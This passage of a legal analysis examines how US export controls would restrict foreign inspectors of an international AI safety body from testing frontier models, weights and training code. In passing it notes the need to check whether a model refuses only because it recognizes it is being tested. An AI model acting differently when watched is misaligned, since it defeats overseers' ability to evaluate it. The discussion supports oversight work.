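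Lutnick relied on the interim power in his letter of June 12. On its face the statute allows him to inform a single company, so the form of the letter was lawful. The first stage is more doubtful. Within a week, four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to ask him whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process and, if not, why it thought it could skip it (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Kessler added to the doubt in July when he testified that no other department had reviewed the letter. The lack of review would not matter if the agencies had identified such models earlier, but the nearest thing on record is a 2018 notice in which BIS asked for comments on a list of broad fields that included AI. A request for comments on neural networks in general is a weak basis for controlling two named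 products eight years later.

### Letters to a single company

Part 744 of the EAR restricts exports according to who will use an item and for what, even if the item is not on any list. Several of its provisions allow BIS to tell a company that a transaction carries an unacceptable risk and now needs a license. BIS may give this notice by telephone and confirm it in writing within two working days.

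Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly before 2026, mostly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains. The letters often come before a broader public rule. Commerce does not publish them, so a safety authority may learn of one only when the lab stops answering its requests. Classifying a model as EAR99 does not protect it from such a letter, because the provision covers any item subject to the EAR.

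Lutnick's second legal basis was one of these provisions, § 744.22(b). It applies where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to a "military-intelligence end use" or "military-intelligence end user" in named countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the two models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for seeing such a risk. But the firm knows of no precedent for using the provision to require a license for every foreign person, whatever the country or purpose.

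The government can argue for the wider reading because the provision covers diversion, and an item can reach Chinese intelligence through a customer in Seoul or London as well as by a direct sale. It is not absurd to worry about every holder of a product that a thief can copy without a trace. Lutnick's letter of June 26 fits this argument. According to Axios, he wrote that Commerce had evaluated "diversion risks" before it cleared the trusted partners.

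But the same reasoning would justify a worldwide license requirement for almost any valuable software. The regulation names countries and refers to "specific" exports, and those limits would have no effect if the possibility of diversion were enough to cover everyone. Commerce would need some reason to think that a tester at AISI, or a German engineer employed by Anthropic, was a likely route to a Chinese or Russian spy agency. The House members asked for the facts and technical evaluations behind the finding, and asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability.

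Both of Lutnick's legal grounds also depend on the premise, which Mayer Brown calls novel, that the model itself is an item under the EAR and that giving someone access to it over the internet is an export. If that premise is wrong, both grounds fail regardless of how much risk there was.

The letter was therefore legally weak as a worldwide order. A narrower order, covering exports to the named countries and to customers with known links to them, would have been much easier to defend. But this weakness did little to help anyone who lost access. Congress exempted actions under ECRA from ordinary judicial review of agency decisions, so a challenger has to argue that Commerce exceeded its statutory authority or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, the Anthropic customer that sued, argued that Commerce had exceeded its statutory authority, but its case was still pending when Commerce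 withdrew the controls. A court might take months to strike down a letter that takes effect the same evening, so an authority should plan as if such letters are valid.

### If the State Department treats a model as a military item

Most entries on the State Department's Munitions List describe weapons, military equipment and the data needed to make or use them, and an ordinary frontier model is none of these. A version that a lab has trained further for a weapons program could be, and so could records describing how it works with the weapon.

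Category XXI of State's list is a temporary category, much like 0Y521, for articles that warrant military controls but have no entry yet. A single office director decides what goes in it. Congress barred the courts from reviewing the decision to designate something as a defense article. A company that doubts which regime applies can ask State for a ruling, called a commodity jurisdiction determination, but the ruling may go against it.

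There is no public evidence that the State Department considered this for Mythos 5, even though officials described the model's hacking abilities as a military danger. The practical risk for a joint lab is that ITAR-controlled material gets mixed with the rest of its work. If the host state's armed forces use the same model, their customized version and its test results may fall under the ITAR while the base model stays under the EAR. Storing the military material separately from the start will make inspectors' work easier.

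### Published material and fundamental research

Published information is outside the EAR. Section 734.7 treats information as published once it is available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further, for instance in a library, at an open conference or on a public website. National Law Review explains that ECCN 4E091 did not cover open-weight models for this reason. An inspector of any nationality can download and analyze the weights of such a model, and the lab that made it can discuss what is already public without making an export.

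A closed frontier model does not count as published merely because the public can use it, since its weights and training code stay secret. The developer's published papers and safety reports are free of export controls, but the unpublished details behind them are not.

Because of the exclusion, while ECCN 4E091 was in the regulations, a developer could have posted its weights publicly without a license but might have needed one to show them to a single inspector. The regulatory text, archived online in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), makes clear that its guidelines for data centers do not restrict intentional publication. BIS left this gap because it knew of no open model above the threshold and judged that the benefits of open weights to small firms and safety researchers outweighed the risks for the time being. But a developer loses control of its weights once they are public,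 as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, so no safety authority could recommend publication as a way around a license.

The exclusion for fundamental research, in § 734.8, does not cover frontier models. It applies to research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, as long as they have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national-security reasons. Companies can use it as well as universities, but a commercial lab guards its weights and training methods as trade secrets, and a joint lab of several governments would guard them for security too.

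Inspectors who intend to publish their findings can often claim the fundamental research exclusion for their own results. A new method for detecting deception in a model, for example, is fundamental research if it is developed for open publication. But the exclusion does not cover controlled material that someone releases to the researchers for their work. If the weights need a license, that requirement applies even if the researchers plan to publish. An authority can still use the exclusion for much of its staff by letting them develop and test methods on open models, and keeping the closed model for those who have clearance.

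### Technology, software or neither

Whenever weights do need a license, it matters what kind of item they are, because the deemed-export rule does not cover object code.

BIS has not been consistent about whether model weights are software or technology. In 2025 it put weights in the technology group, but in the same document it described AI models as "software programs". The EAR's definitions do not settle the question. They define a program as a sequence of instructions for a computer, whereas weights are numbers that a fairly short program multiplies and adds. One can argue that weights are technology because they are information needed to run the model, but this is a little circular, since there is hardly a model without them. Lutnick's letter did not resolve the matter. Mayer Brown notes that it failed to identify any item for which the two models were the necessary information. The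 EAR's definition of technology does include the word "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996 and refers to something else.

The best argument for treating weights as object code is that people cannot read them. Someone looking at a page of compiled code learns very little about how to write the program, and weights reveal even less about how to train the model. But inspectors analyze the weights to work out what the model represents internally and why it behaves as it does, and some of what they learn could help a rival developer.

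Suppose that BIS has imposed a license requirement on a model, and a Dutch inspector without a green card wants to work on its weights in San Francisco:

- If weights are technology, the lab needs a license before it reveals them to her.
- If they are object code, giving her access inside the United States is not a deemed export, although sending her a copy in The Hague would still be an export.
- If they are neither technology nor software, and not a commodity either, the EAR does not apply to them at all.

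Given the penalties, no careful lab will rely on the second or third reading. Until BIS or a court decides otherwise, it is sensible to assume that weights are technology and training code is source code. Unpublished notes on how to set up a training run are technology on any reading. A lab can also ask BIS for a formal classification, which would be worth doing before foreign inspectors arrive, even though BIS could still impose a license requirement by letter later.

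### Whether the First Amendment limits such controls

In the 1990s, the US government required licenses to export encryption software, and programmers argued that this was censorship. A Ninth Circuit panel held in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999) that the license requirement for encryption source code was an unconstitutional prior restraint, but the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. The Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

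Neither case answers the question for weights, because no one reads weights to learn an idea. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. In older film censorship cases, the Supreme Court required quick decisions and prompt access to a judge, neither of which is provided by an is-informed letter that applies "until further notice".

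The government already has an answer from the encryption disputes. In a note to ECCN 5D002, BIS says it controls encryption software for its "functional capacity" and not for any "informational value". BIS could add the same sentence to an entry on weights. But that would be hard to reconcile with classifying weights as technology, which the EAR define as information. The government may therefore have to choose between the functional argument, which is its best in court, and the technology classification, which is its surest way of applying the controls to foreign staff inside the United States.

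This constitutional debate is unlikely to help inspectors much. The claim is strongest for a developer who wants to publish weights. A lab that gives them to a treaty body under strict secrecy is not communicating with the public, and a judge could easily see the transfer as the delivery of a dangerous product.

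## Which oversight tasks count as an export

When the government requires a license to export a model, a foreign inspector in a US office can still do part of her job without one. Inside the United States, her work involves an export only when someone releases or otherwise transfers technology or source code to her. She could test the model without receiving an export, but she would receive one if an engineer explained to her, even in casual conversation, how the lab trained it.

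### What counts as a release

BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines "release" in 15 CFR 734.15. A release happens when a foreign person's inspection of an item reveals technology or source code to her. It also happens when someone passes technology or source code to her in conversation or in writing, in the United States or abroad.

The important word in the definition is "reveals". BIS's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), which introduced this wording, explains that someone who briefly sees a machine does not necessarily learn how to develop or produce it. "Theoretical or potential access" is not a release either, because it reveals nothing. Some commenters wanted the definition to say this more explicitly, but BIS considered it clear enough. An inspector can therefore walk past the servers that store a model's weights without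 causing a release.

For a task to count as an export, what the foreign-national staff member learns must also be technology. If she finds out how often a model refuses dangerous requests, she knows something about the product, but not how to build it.

The deemed-export rule covers "releasing or otherwise transferring" technology or source code, so a lab that hands an inspector a drive containing its training code has probably made a deemed export even if she never opens it. If the drive leaves the country unencrypted, that is certainly an export, because sending an item abroad counts whether or not anyone reads it. This applies to object code too.

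Sharing knowledge from memory also counts as an export. BIS proposed a separate paragraph on Americans abroad who reveal to foreigners what they learned in the United States, but dropped it because the rules on inspections and exchanges already covered the case. An American engineer who flies to the authority's office in The Hague without a laptop can still release the lab's training methods by answering questions there.

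### Passwords and encrypted copies

Inspectors often get accounts on a lab's systems well before they need them. An unused account gives only potential access, which is not a release. Once someone uses a password to open a controlled file, BIS regards that person, not whoever stored the file, as the cause of the release. This rule has no knowledge requirement, so an inspector who opens a folder without knowing it contains controlled training notes has still released them to herself and may be liable.

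The lab has its own duty under § 734.19, which covers "access information". According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), this could be a password, a decryption key or even a file's location. Anyone who provides it knowing that an unlicensed release of technology will result needs the same permission as for releasing the technology itself. In export law, knowledge includes being aware of a high probability that the release will happen. A lab that gives a foreign inspector a login to its training code so that she can do her job would find it hard to deny that it expected her to see the code.

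Encryption allows somewhat more. Under § 734.18, sending or storing technology or software is not an export if all of the following are true:

- it is unclassified
- it has end-to-end encryption, and no third party has the means to decrypt it
- the encryption meets a US federal standard or works at least as well
- nobody intentionally stores it in one of a group of countries that includes China

Forethought's plan would split a model's encrypted weights among the founding members. The project could probably send the encrypted pieces to Tokyo and Berlin without a license. Giving the founders the keys would separately need permission if sending the unencrypted weights did. The rule that allows encrypted data to be sent without a license would not cover the pieces if the United States classified the weights.

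### What BIS told cloud companies

A foreign tester who prompts a model through an interface sends text to the lab's servers and gets text back, while the model stays on those servers. BIS considered similar arrangements in three advisory opinions, which are letters explaining how it applies the rules to the facts a company has described.

In the first, BIS (2009) told a company that rented out computing power that its service was not subject to the EAR, because the company sent the customer no commodity, software or technology. The company therefore didn't have to ask about customers' nationality. BIS added two qualifications that matter for AI labs. Unpublished manuals or advice that teach a customer to use the service can be technology, and a separate rule, § 744.6, forbids Americans to provide even an uncontrolled service without a license if they know it will directly assist certain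 missile projects or the making of chemical or biological weapons. A lab that lets an authority test whether its model helps with pathogens is not knowingly assisting a weapons maker, but it would be wise to record the purpose of the test.

The second opinion, from 2011, was about a cloud provider's foreign network administrators, who could see controlled technology that customers had stored. BIS decided that the provider was not an exporter and therefore made no deemed export. But Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) pointed out that someone who shows controlled technology to a foreign national makes a deemed export without being an exporter in the ordinary sense, which is why the rule says "deemed". The opinion would not help an authority much. Its inspectors, like the administrators, would monitor systems that contain other people's secrets, but the lab would be showing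 them its own technology.

BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) covers the situation closest to prompting a model. A company asked about customers who used software on its servers without downloading it. BIS answered that no export of software took place, since the customer only sent data to the server and received processed data back. The company also asked about foreign government users of certain encryption software, and BIS said they needed no license to use it on a server in the United States. AISI, a foreign public body that uses American software remotely, is in much the same position.

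Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* called the view that remote use of a program is not an export literalist, because the foreign user works with the program exactly as if it were on her own computer. She does, but she cannot copy it, take it apart or pass it on, and export controls exist largely to prevent those things.

Latham & Watkins describes the opinions as specific to their facts, concerned with providers more than users, and never intended as a complete set of rules. BIS warned the company in 2009 that different facts could lead to different obligations. But industry relied on the opinions, and Mayer Brown notes that all three were still on BIS's website after the June 2026 order. As recently as January 2026, CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) simply stated that BIS did not consider cloud computing services to be exports.

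### The tasks one by one

The table applies these rules to an inspector who is a foreign person working in the United States. It assumes that the government requires a license for the model and its technology, and that weights count as technology. The answers for prompting and fine-tuning follow BIS's position before June 2026.

| Task | Does it reveal technology? | How sure is the answer? | Authority |
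|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting through an interface | No, unless an answer itself contains controlled technology | Fairly sure until June 2026, disputed since | § 734.15; BIS opinion of 2009 and BIS opinion of 2014 |
| Prompting a version without safeguards | Nothing more about the model, but a higher chance of controlled answers | Less sure | The same, with the 2014 remark that technology may be exported |
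| Reading logs and test reports | Usually not for scores and transcripts; yes for unpublished training details | Sure once someone has checked the content | § 734.15 and the definition of technology |
| Fine-tuning through an interface | Probably not, if the lab keeps the new weights | Moderately sure | The cloud opinions, by analogy |
| Reading internal activations | Probably, if they show how the lab built the model | Unsure | § 734.15, on inspection |
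| Copying weights | Yes | Fairly sure; certain if the copy goes abroad unencrypted | § 734.13 |
| Reading training code | Yes | Very sure | §§ 734.13 and 734.15 |
| Attending a briefing on training methods | Yes, unless the methods are public | Very sure | § 734.15, on exchanges |
| Holding credentials never used | No, but the lab may need permission to issue them | Sure for the inspector, less so for the lab | BIS rule of 2016; § 734.19 |

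Logs and reports need the most sorting. A transcript shows the model's output, which is rarely technology. But a good internal test report explains why the model failed, and may mention the training data or a change in how the lab rewarded the model. Someone has to read each report before a foreign inspector does, and if that person works for the lab, the lab also decides what the inspector sees.

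Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. Testers use it to find out how easily someone could remove the safeguards. When the inspector fine-tunes a model through an interface, she supplies the examples, the lab's servers adjust the weights, and she can only prompt the new version. By the reasoning of the 2014 opinion, she has received no software. The answer would change if the lab sent her the new weights, or unpublished advice on how to get the best results.

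Activations, the numbers a model calculates on the way from a prompt to an answer, are the hardest case. Researchers study them to see what the model represents internally. The rule covers "other inspection" as well as looking, and inspectors interpret activations with software, so activations may reveal something even though the raw numbers mean nothing to a human reader. The format of a full recording is enough to show how many layers the model has and how wide they are, which labs often keep secret. A careful lab would ask for a license before giving a foreign inspector full recordings, but might not need one for a chart of the results.

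Removing the safeguards changes the model's answers but not what the interface reveals about how the model was built. A tester who prompts Mythos 5 sees no more of the weights than one who prompts Fable 5.

### Can answers give the model away?

The June 2026 order contradicted this older position because, as Mayer Brown read it, the letter treated remote access to a model as a release. Lutnick did not explain how a user's prompt could release a model, so outside lawyers have had to work out what the government might argue.

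One argument that access to a model is equivalent to release relies on the risk of distillation. Someone sends a trained model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train another model, which picks up many of the first one's abilities. The Harvard Law Review essay expects Commerce to make this argument, and notes that Anthropic itself has often warned that foreign labs such as DeepSeek extract capabilities this way.

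This argument is stronger than it may seem, because BIS wrote its cloud opinions about services that don't teach customers how to build a competing service. Editing photographs in an online program doesn't help a customer build her own photo editor, but she can use a language model's output to build a competing model. The government could fairly say that the facts have changed, and BIS warned in 2009 that such a change might matter.

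But the argument does not justify an order against every foreign person. When a lawyer in Toronto asks a model to summarize a contract, the summary does not reveal how the model works. She could ask a few million more questions and train a model on the answers, but that possibility is potential access, which BIS said in 2016 was not a release. If someone does collect answers on that scale, the government has a reason to act against that customer.

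Distillation also does not copy the weights. The person doing it needs their own computers, training code and starting model, and ends up with different weights. The government could reply that the answers became technology when someone used them to develop the new model. But it would then have to treat ordinary text as technology because of what a reader might later do with it, and almost any text can serve as training data.

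Harvard Law Review also compares distillation with object code. A skilled programmer can work backward from object code to something like the source code, though the process is slow and difficult, but the deemed-export rule doesn't cover object code. The essay argues that model access likewise shouldn't count as a deemed export merely because someone might distill the model.

The comparison works well inside the United States and, if anything, understates the point, since object code gives a person the entire working program and a login gives them none of it. It works less well for users abroad, because sending object code out of the country is an export. A tester in London therefore can't use the exclusion and has to rely on the cloud opinions. The comparison also assumes that distillation is about as hard as reverse engineering. If distillation has become much easier, BIS would have a good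 reason to write a new rule for it, but not to read one into the existing definition.

A safety authority would look more like a distiller than most customers do, because its testers run automated tests with very large numbers of prompts and keep the answers. But the lab would know who the testers are and what the tests are for.

### When an answer is itself controlled

Another possibility, raised by law professor Alan Rozenshtein and described in the Harvard Law Review, is that a single answer counts as technology if it contains information needed to develop something else that the rules control. This would avoid the problem of showing a release, because the user reads the answer.

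Suppose a German inspector asks a model to design part of an advanced processor, and it produces a new and usable design of the kind that ECCN 3E001 covers. If an American engineer had emailed her the same design, that would have been an export. The definition of technology depends on what the information is for, so it would be odd if a design didn't count because a machine wrote it. BIS also allowed for this possibility in 2014, when it found no export of software but told the software company that "there may be export of technology in this context".

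I don't expect the 2009 opinion to protect a lab. In it, BIS said that a provider of rented computing power was not the exporter of the data a customer produced with it. Those customers brought their own data and ran their own programs, and the provider could not see what they were doing, whereas a lab supplies the knowledge in the answer.

The theory fails to justify the June order, though. Harvard Law Review points out that Lutnick's letter named the models, not their answers, and did not identify any controlled items that the answers would help someone develop. The letter also covered answers that did not exist yet, which again makes them potential access. Most answers contain nothing controlled, or repeat information that is already public and therefore outside the EAR. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS may have wanted only to address what these models could produce for an attacker, not to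 claim authority over AI models in general. That aim would fit Rozenshtein's theory better, but requiring a license for every foreign user is still a very broad way to pursue it.

The theory is more of a problem for safety testers than for other users because testers ask for dangerous material on purpose. If a test shows that a model can design something on the control list, the model's answer may itself be an unlicensed export to the tester. Neither the tester nor the lab can tell beforehand which prompt will produce such an answer. The risk is highest with a version that has no safeguards, which is also the version to test to learn what a thief could do with the model.

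The government could also argue from § 734.19, which since December 2024 has provided that a key allowing someone to use software needs the same license as the software itself. If BIS treated a model as software, it could say that the access code a lab gives a foreign tester is such a key. The section seems to be written for ordinary software licensing, since it refers to an "initial export" of the software together with its key, and a cloud user never receives the software. I think the 2014 opinion is still the better guide, but the wording of § 734.19 is broad enough that a lab's lawyers would have to consider this argument.

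### The Legion lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, the Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, gave a court the chance to decide whether using a model is an export when it filed a complaint in Washington on June 23, 2026. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the model was integral to building and running its platform. It claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, as The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported, and planned to ask for an injunction.

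Legion mainly argued that neither the Export Control Reform Act nor § 734.13 allows Commerce to treat cloud access as a release. BIS's own statements made this a strong argument. The company also argued that Fable 5 is "informational material", which Congress has exempted from the president's emergency economic powers. That argument seems weaker, because Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act and the EAR, and the exemption is in a different statute.

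Commerce withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, and there is no public report of a ruling in the case. Courts normally dismiss a challenge to an order that no longer exists. They can make an exception if the government is free to repeat what it did, and Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. Unless a judge applies that exception, the next foreign tester to lose access will face the same unanswered question.

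### The Remote Access Security Act

A bill in Congress, the *Remote Access Security Act*, would give BIS explicit power over remote use. The House passed it on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22, after an earlier version stalled in the Senate. It was still a bill on June 25, when the advocacy group FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) endorsed it, and there is no public sign that it has since become law.

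The bill would let BIS regulate a foreign person's access to a controlled item over a network, if the Secretary of Commerce decides that using the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The House text adds remote access to the 2018 Act as a separate activity, next to exports, reexports and in-country transfers. The addition would hardly be needed if remote access already counted as one of those three. Senator Dave McCormick, who sponsors the Senate version, has said that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when someone uses advanced chips remotely. Mayer Brown concludes that Congress sees a need for more authority, but the June letter appears to be based on the view that BIS already had it.

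I would not put too much weight on this, because a bill that only one chamber has passed is weak evidence of what an older law means, and Congress sometimes legislates to settle a doubt. *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), a press release from Senator Dave McCormick's office, said only that the 2018 Act "does not explicitly address" remote access, a more cautious claim than the senator's own. The sponsors were also thinking mainly of Chinese companies that rent American chips. The bill supports the older reading, but BIS's own opinions are stronger evidence for it.

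The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has issued an interim rule on remote access to advanced chips, which it says brings the controls on remote use closer to those on shipping the hardware. The rule does not show that prompting a model is an export, because BIS can restrict how a buyer uses a chip through conditions on the sale, and a lab that answers a foreign user's prompt has not sold a chip. A drafter should still check the definitions described here against the new rule, since they date from April 2026.

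If the bill became law, BIS would not have to show that a release occurred before requiring a license for foreign nationals to prompt a model. BIS would first have to write regulations, and could limit them to chips. The House definition covers access only "from a location other than where the item is physically located". This could help an authority, because a foreign inspector who prompted a model from inside the data center would not be using it remotely, though BIS might read "location" more narrowly.

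### What foreign inspectors would lose

If a court adopted BIS's older position, foreign inspectors could still prompt a model subject to a license requirement and read most of its transcripts. They would lose access to the weights, the training code and the technical briefings, and probably to the activations. They could find out that a model answers a dangerous question, but they would have much more trouble with the most useful checks, such as finding out whether a model refuses only because it recognizes the test.

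American colleagues could not simply do these checks and explain the results to foreign staff. If an American inspector reads the training code and tells her Korean colleague how the reward works, she has released that technology to him, even though both work for the same authority. She could tell him that the model failed a test, but she might need a license to explain why.

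## Whose nationality counts, and who is left

Before a lab shows controlled material to a foreign inspector, it has to know which country it would be exporting to, because the license requirement may depend on the country. The answer is obvious for someone who has one passport and has always lived in one place. But an international authority will attract people who have emigrated, naturalized or inherited a second citizenship, and the EAR and the ITAR can assign the same person to different countries.

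### One country under the EAR, several under the ITAR

The EAR assign each person to a single country, the one where they most recently obtained citizenship or permanent residency. CustomsMobile, a site that reproduces US regulations, still had that wording at its last check in February 2026. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* say that, "as a general policy", the most recently obtained status counts. A woman born in Iran who became a Canadian citizen in 2015 is therefore treated as Canadian. If she obtains permanent residency in France in 2027, she will be treated as French, even if she still travels on a Canadian passport. A temporary work visa would not change her classification.

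This test helps people who have left a hostile country for good, but it can also work against someone who settles in one. A British inspector who acquires permanent residency in China counts as Chinese from that day, and a lab that checks only her passport will miss the change.

The ITAR can assign a person to several countries at once. They treat a release to that person in the United States as an export to every country where the person "has held or holds citizenship or holds permanent residency", in the version CustomsMobile checked in May 2025. The law firm WSGR gives the example of a Haitian citizen who later became Canadian. The EAR treat him as Canadian, and the ITAR treat him as both.

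Some compliance offices also count the country of birth, though the current definition does not mention it. Mississippi State University's *What is the difference, between how the EAR and ITAR define* tells researchers to treat a Canadian permanent resident born in France as both Canadian and French. That is usually correct, since most people are citizens of the country they were born in, but a child born in Tehran to German diplomats may never have been Iranian.

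In 2022 the State Department proposed to stop counting past citizenships. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense export regulations to be amended*, the department had concluded from experience that a former citizenship should not automatically turn a release into an export to that country. Under the proposal, the Haitian-born Canadian would have counted only as Canadian, provided he had renounced his Haitian citizenship. The department does not seem to have finalized the rule, and Boston College's *Key Definitions* still gives the old wording. The change would have done little for Iranians, because Iran makes it very hard to renounce citizenship.

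### Green cards, asylum and G-4 visas

Like the EAR definition, the ITAR definition of a foreign person in CustomsMobile's *§ 120.63* excludes US permanent residents and protected persons and includes international organizations. Only the United States can grant this protected status, so a Syrian whom Germany accepted as a refugee is still a foreign person in California.

Foreign officials of international organizations usually live in the United States on G-4 visas. A G-4 visa gives only temporary status, so an official who has worked in Washington for twenty years is still a foreign person. Diplomatic rank does not exempt an official either, since BIS expressly lists diplomats among the people the deemed-export rules cover.

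An inspector with a green card could lose her exemption by joining the authority. Under US immigration law, a permanent resident who takes a job that would qualify her for a G-4 visa moves to temporary status, unless she signs a waiver of the privileges and immunities that come with the job. If she signs, she keeps her green card and her access to the model, but gives up protections meant to keep the host state from pressuring her. The United States could in theory avoid the deemed-export rule by offering every inspector a green card, but each would then face the same choice.

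### Ten members under four rules

Suppose that an authority with its office in the United States has ten members:

- two US citizens
- one Chinese citizen with a US green card, who has signed the waiver
- two Britons
- one Canadian, born in Iran, who naturalized after leaving
- one French, one Indian, one Brazilian and one Chinese member

The last seven hold G-4 visas. The charter requires six members for a decision. Nobody has obtained an export license yet. The table shows who could see the controlled material under four rules.

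| Member | License for every foreign person | License for China and similar states only | ITAR material | Weights under ECCN 4E091 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two US citizens | Access | Access | Access | Access |
| Chinese citizen with green card | Access | Access | Access | Access |
| Two Britons | No access | Access | License possible | Unclear |
| Iranian-born Canadian | No access | Access | License normally refused | Unclear |
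| French member | No access | Access | License possible | Unclear |
| Indian member | No access | Access | License possible | Unclear |
| Brazilian member | No access | Access | License possible | Unclear |
| Chinese member | No access | No access | License normally refused | Unclear |
| **Access without a license** | **3** | **9** | **3** | **At least 3** |

A rule like the June 2026 order leaves only three members who can see all the evidence, which is half the quorum. Two are Americans, and the third depends on the US government for her right to live in the country. The other seven could still attend and vote, so the authority might formally have a quorum. But they would be voting without having seen the evidence, and their colleagues could not fully explain it to them. If the charter allowed only informed members to vote, the authority could not decide anything. Lowering the quorum to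 three would let it work again, but every decision would rest with people tied to the host state.

The wording of such a rule can change how many people keep access. Lutnick's letter used the EAR term "foreign person", which excludes green card holders, but Anthropic described the order as restricting "foreign nationals". A cautious lab that took Anthropic's phrase literally would shut out the Chinese citizen with the green card and leave only the two Americans. Because the letter applied to every destination, an American member who opened the model from a hotel in Paris would also have needed a license.

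If a rule aimed only at China and similar states uses the ordinary EAR test, nine members keep their access. They include the Iranian-born Canadian, because her Canadian citizenship is her most recent. If the rule also counted past citizenships, as the ITAR do, she would lose access and eight members would remain. Either number is enough for a quorum, so the host state cannot stop the authority's work simply by delaying licenses.

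The burden falls on one member state, China. The Chinese member would have to rely on colleagues for everything he could not inspect, and Beijing would be very unlikely to accept the green-card holder as its representative. This would make the joint US-Chinese lab that Goldstein and Salib propose unworkable, but not most of the other proposed joint projects, because China is not a member of them.

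The ITAR again leaves three members with immediate access, but licenses for the two Britons, the French member, the Indian and the Brazilian could raise the total to eight. The State Department normally refuses licenses for China and Iran, so the Chinese member and the Iranian-born Canadian would probably remain without access. State would have to license only three of the five eligible members for the authority to reach its quorum, and it could choose which three. Even if State never refused anyone, a member who expected to need a license renewed might hesitate to criticize the host state's lab, which would threaten the authority's independence.

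The British members may benefit from a State Department rule in the Federal Register that provides a license exemption for defense trade with Australia and the United Kingdom, except for listed technologies, and faster licensing for those two countries and Canada. However, the exemption depends on more than a person's passport, and an international authority is not a British organization. The faster licensing for Canada would not help the Iranian-born member much, because under the ITAR a release to her is also an export to Iran. The list of countries and the policy on refusals can also change. Crowell & Moring report that the State Department revised its policy-of-denial provisions on September 18, 2026, with immediate effect.

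### The employee exclusion in ECCN 4E091

The rescinded control on model weights had an employee exclusion that looked helpful to a multinational staff. It covered permanent regular employees of companies headquartered in the favored countries, so a British lab could have shown controlled weights to its Indian engineers without a license for each of them. The exclusion depended mainly on who employed a person, as did the list of trusted partners in Lutnick's letter of June 26.

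The authority's members probably could not have used it. A treaty organization is not a company in the ordinary sense. It is also unclear where such a body would count as headquartered. An office in Washington would suggest the United States, but BIS often considers where a company's ultimate parent is based, to stop a Chinese firm from buying chips through a subsidiary in Singapore. The authority's closest equivalent to a parent is its member states, which in this example include China.

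Seconded staff would have had a further problem. Governments often lend officials to international bodies for two or three years and keep paying their salaries. Another part of the EAR defines a "permanent and regular employee" as someone an organization employs for at least a year, or a contract worker who works full time and exclusively under its direction and whose agency has no role beyond supplying her. If BIS had applied that definition to ECCN 4E091, an AISI researcher on loan to the authority might not have qualified, since she would still be a British civil servant and would probably report to AISI.

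If the exclusion did not apply, three members would have kept access to the weights and the other seven would have needed licenses. The two Britons, the Canadian and the French member would have had a fair chance of getting them if BIS had judged each member by country. The Indian, the Brazilian and the Chinese member would have faced a presumption of denial. If only the first four had received licenses, the authority would have had seven informed members, enough for a quorum, and all but the green-card holder would have been from the host state or its allies. On the most generous reading of the exclusion, all ten would have kept access.

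The difference between three and ten thus depended on whether a treaty body counts as a company, a question nobody had reason to settle when BIS wrote the rule. ECCN 4E091 covered only the weights, not training code or technical briefings, so the foreign members could have continued with that part of their work unless another entry covered it.

### What US discrimination law protects

A lab that screens people by nationality can break discrimination law while trying to obey export law. Section 1324b of Title 8 of the US Code bars most employers from discriminating by citizenship status when they hire, fire or recruit. It protects US citizens, refugees, people granted asylum and many permanent residents. An employer may still discriminate if another law, a regulation, an executive order or a government contract requires it.

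Export controls rarely provide that excuse, because they treat the same protected groups the way they treat Americans. A lab therefore cannot say that the EAR forced it to reject a refugee's application. The Justice Department made this point in 2023 guidance that also advised employers to keep export checks separate from the paperwork that proves a new employee may work in the United States.

General Motors had combined its export compliance check with its check of new hires' permission to work. It asked permanent residents for an unexpired foreign passport before they could start work, and in April 2023 it agreed to pay $365,000 in civil penalties. That August the Justice Department sued SpaceX, alleging that the company had discouraged refugees and people granted asylum from applying by wrongly claiming that export rules barred it from hiring them. The department dropped the case in February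 2025, so no court decided whether SpaceX had broken the law. The statute against hiring discrimination has not changed, and a lab that advertises a job for "US citizens only" on export grounds still takes a legal risk.

Section 1324b does almost nothing for the seven members on G-4 visas, because it does not protect temporary visa holders from discrimination by citizenship status and because they work for the authority, not the lab. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, but the Supreme Court held in *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing* (1973) that this does not by itself cover citizenship. A lab would have a weaker legal defense if it rejected its own employees because of where they were born. The EAR do not require a lab to ask about birthplace, so a lab that uses the ITAR questionnaire for everyone collects sensitive information it may not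 need.

Permanent residents lose § 1324b's protection if they do not apply for US citizenship within six months of becoming eligible. If the Chinese citizen with the green card missed that deadline, the export rules would still treat her as an American. But if she worked for the lab and it kept her away from the model as a precaution, she could not use § 1324b to challenge the decision.

### Canada, Australia and the 2011 compromise

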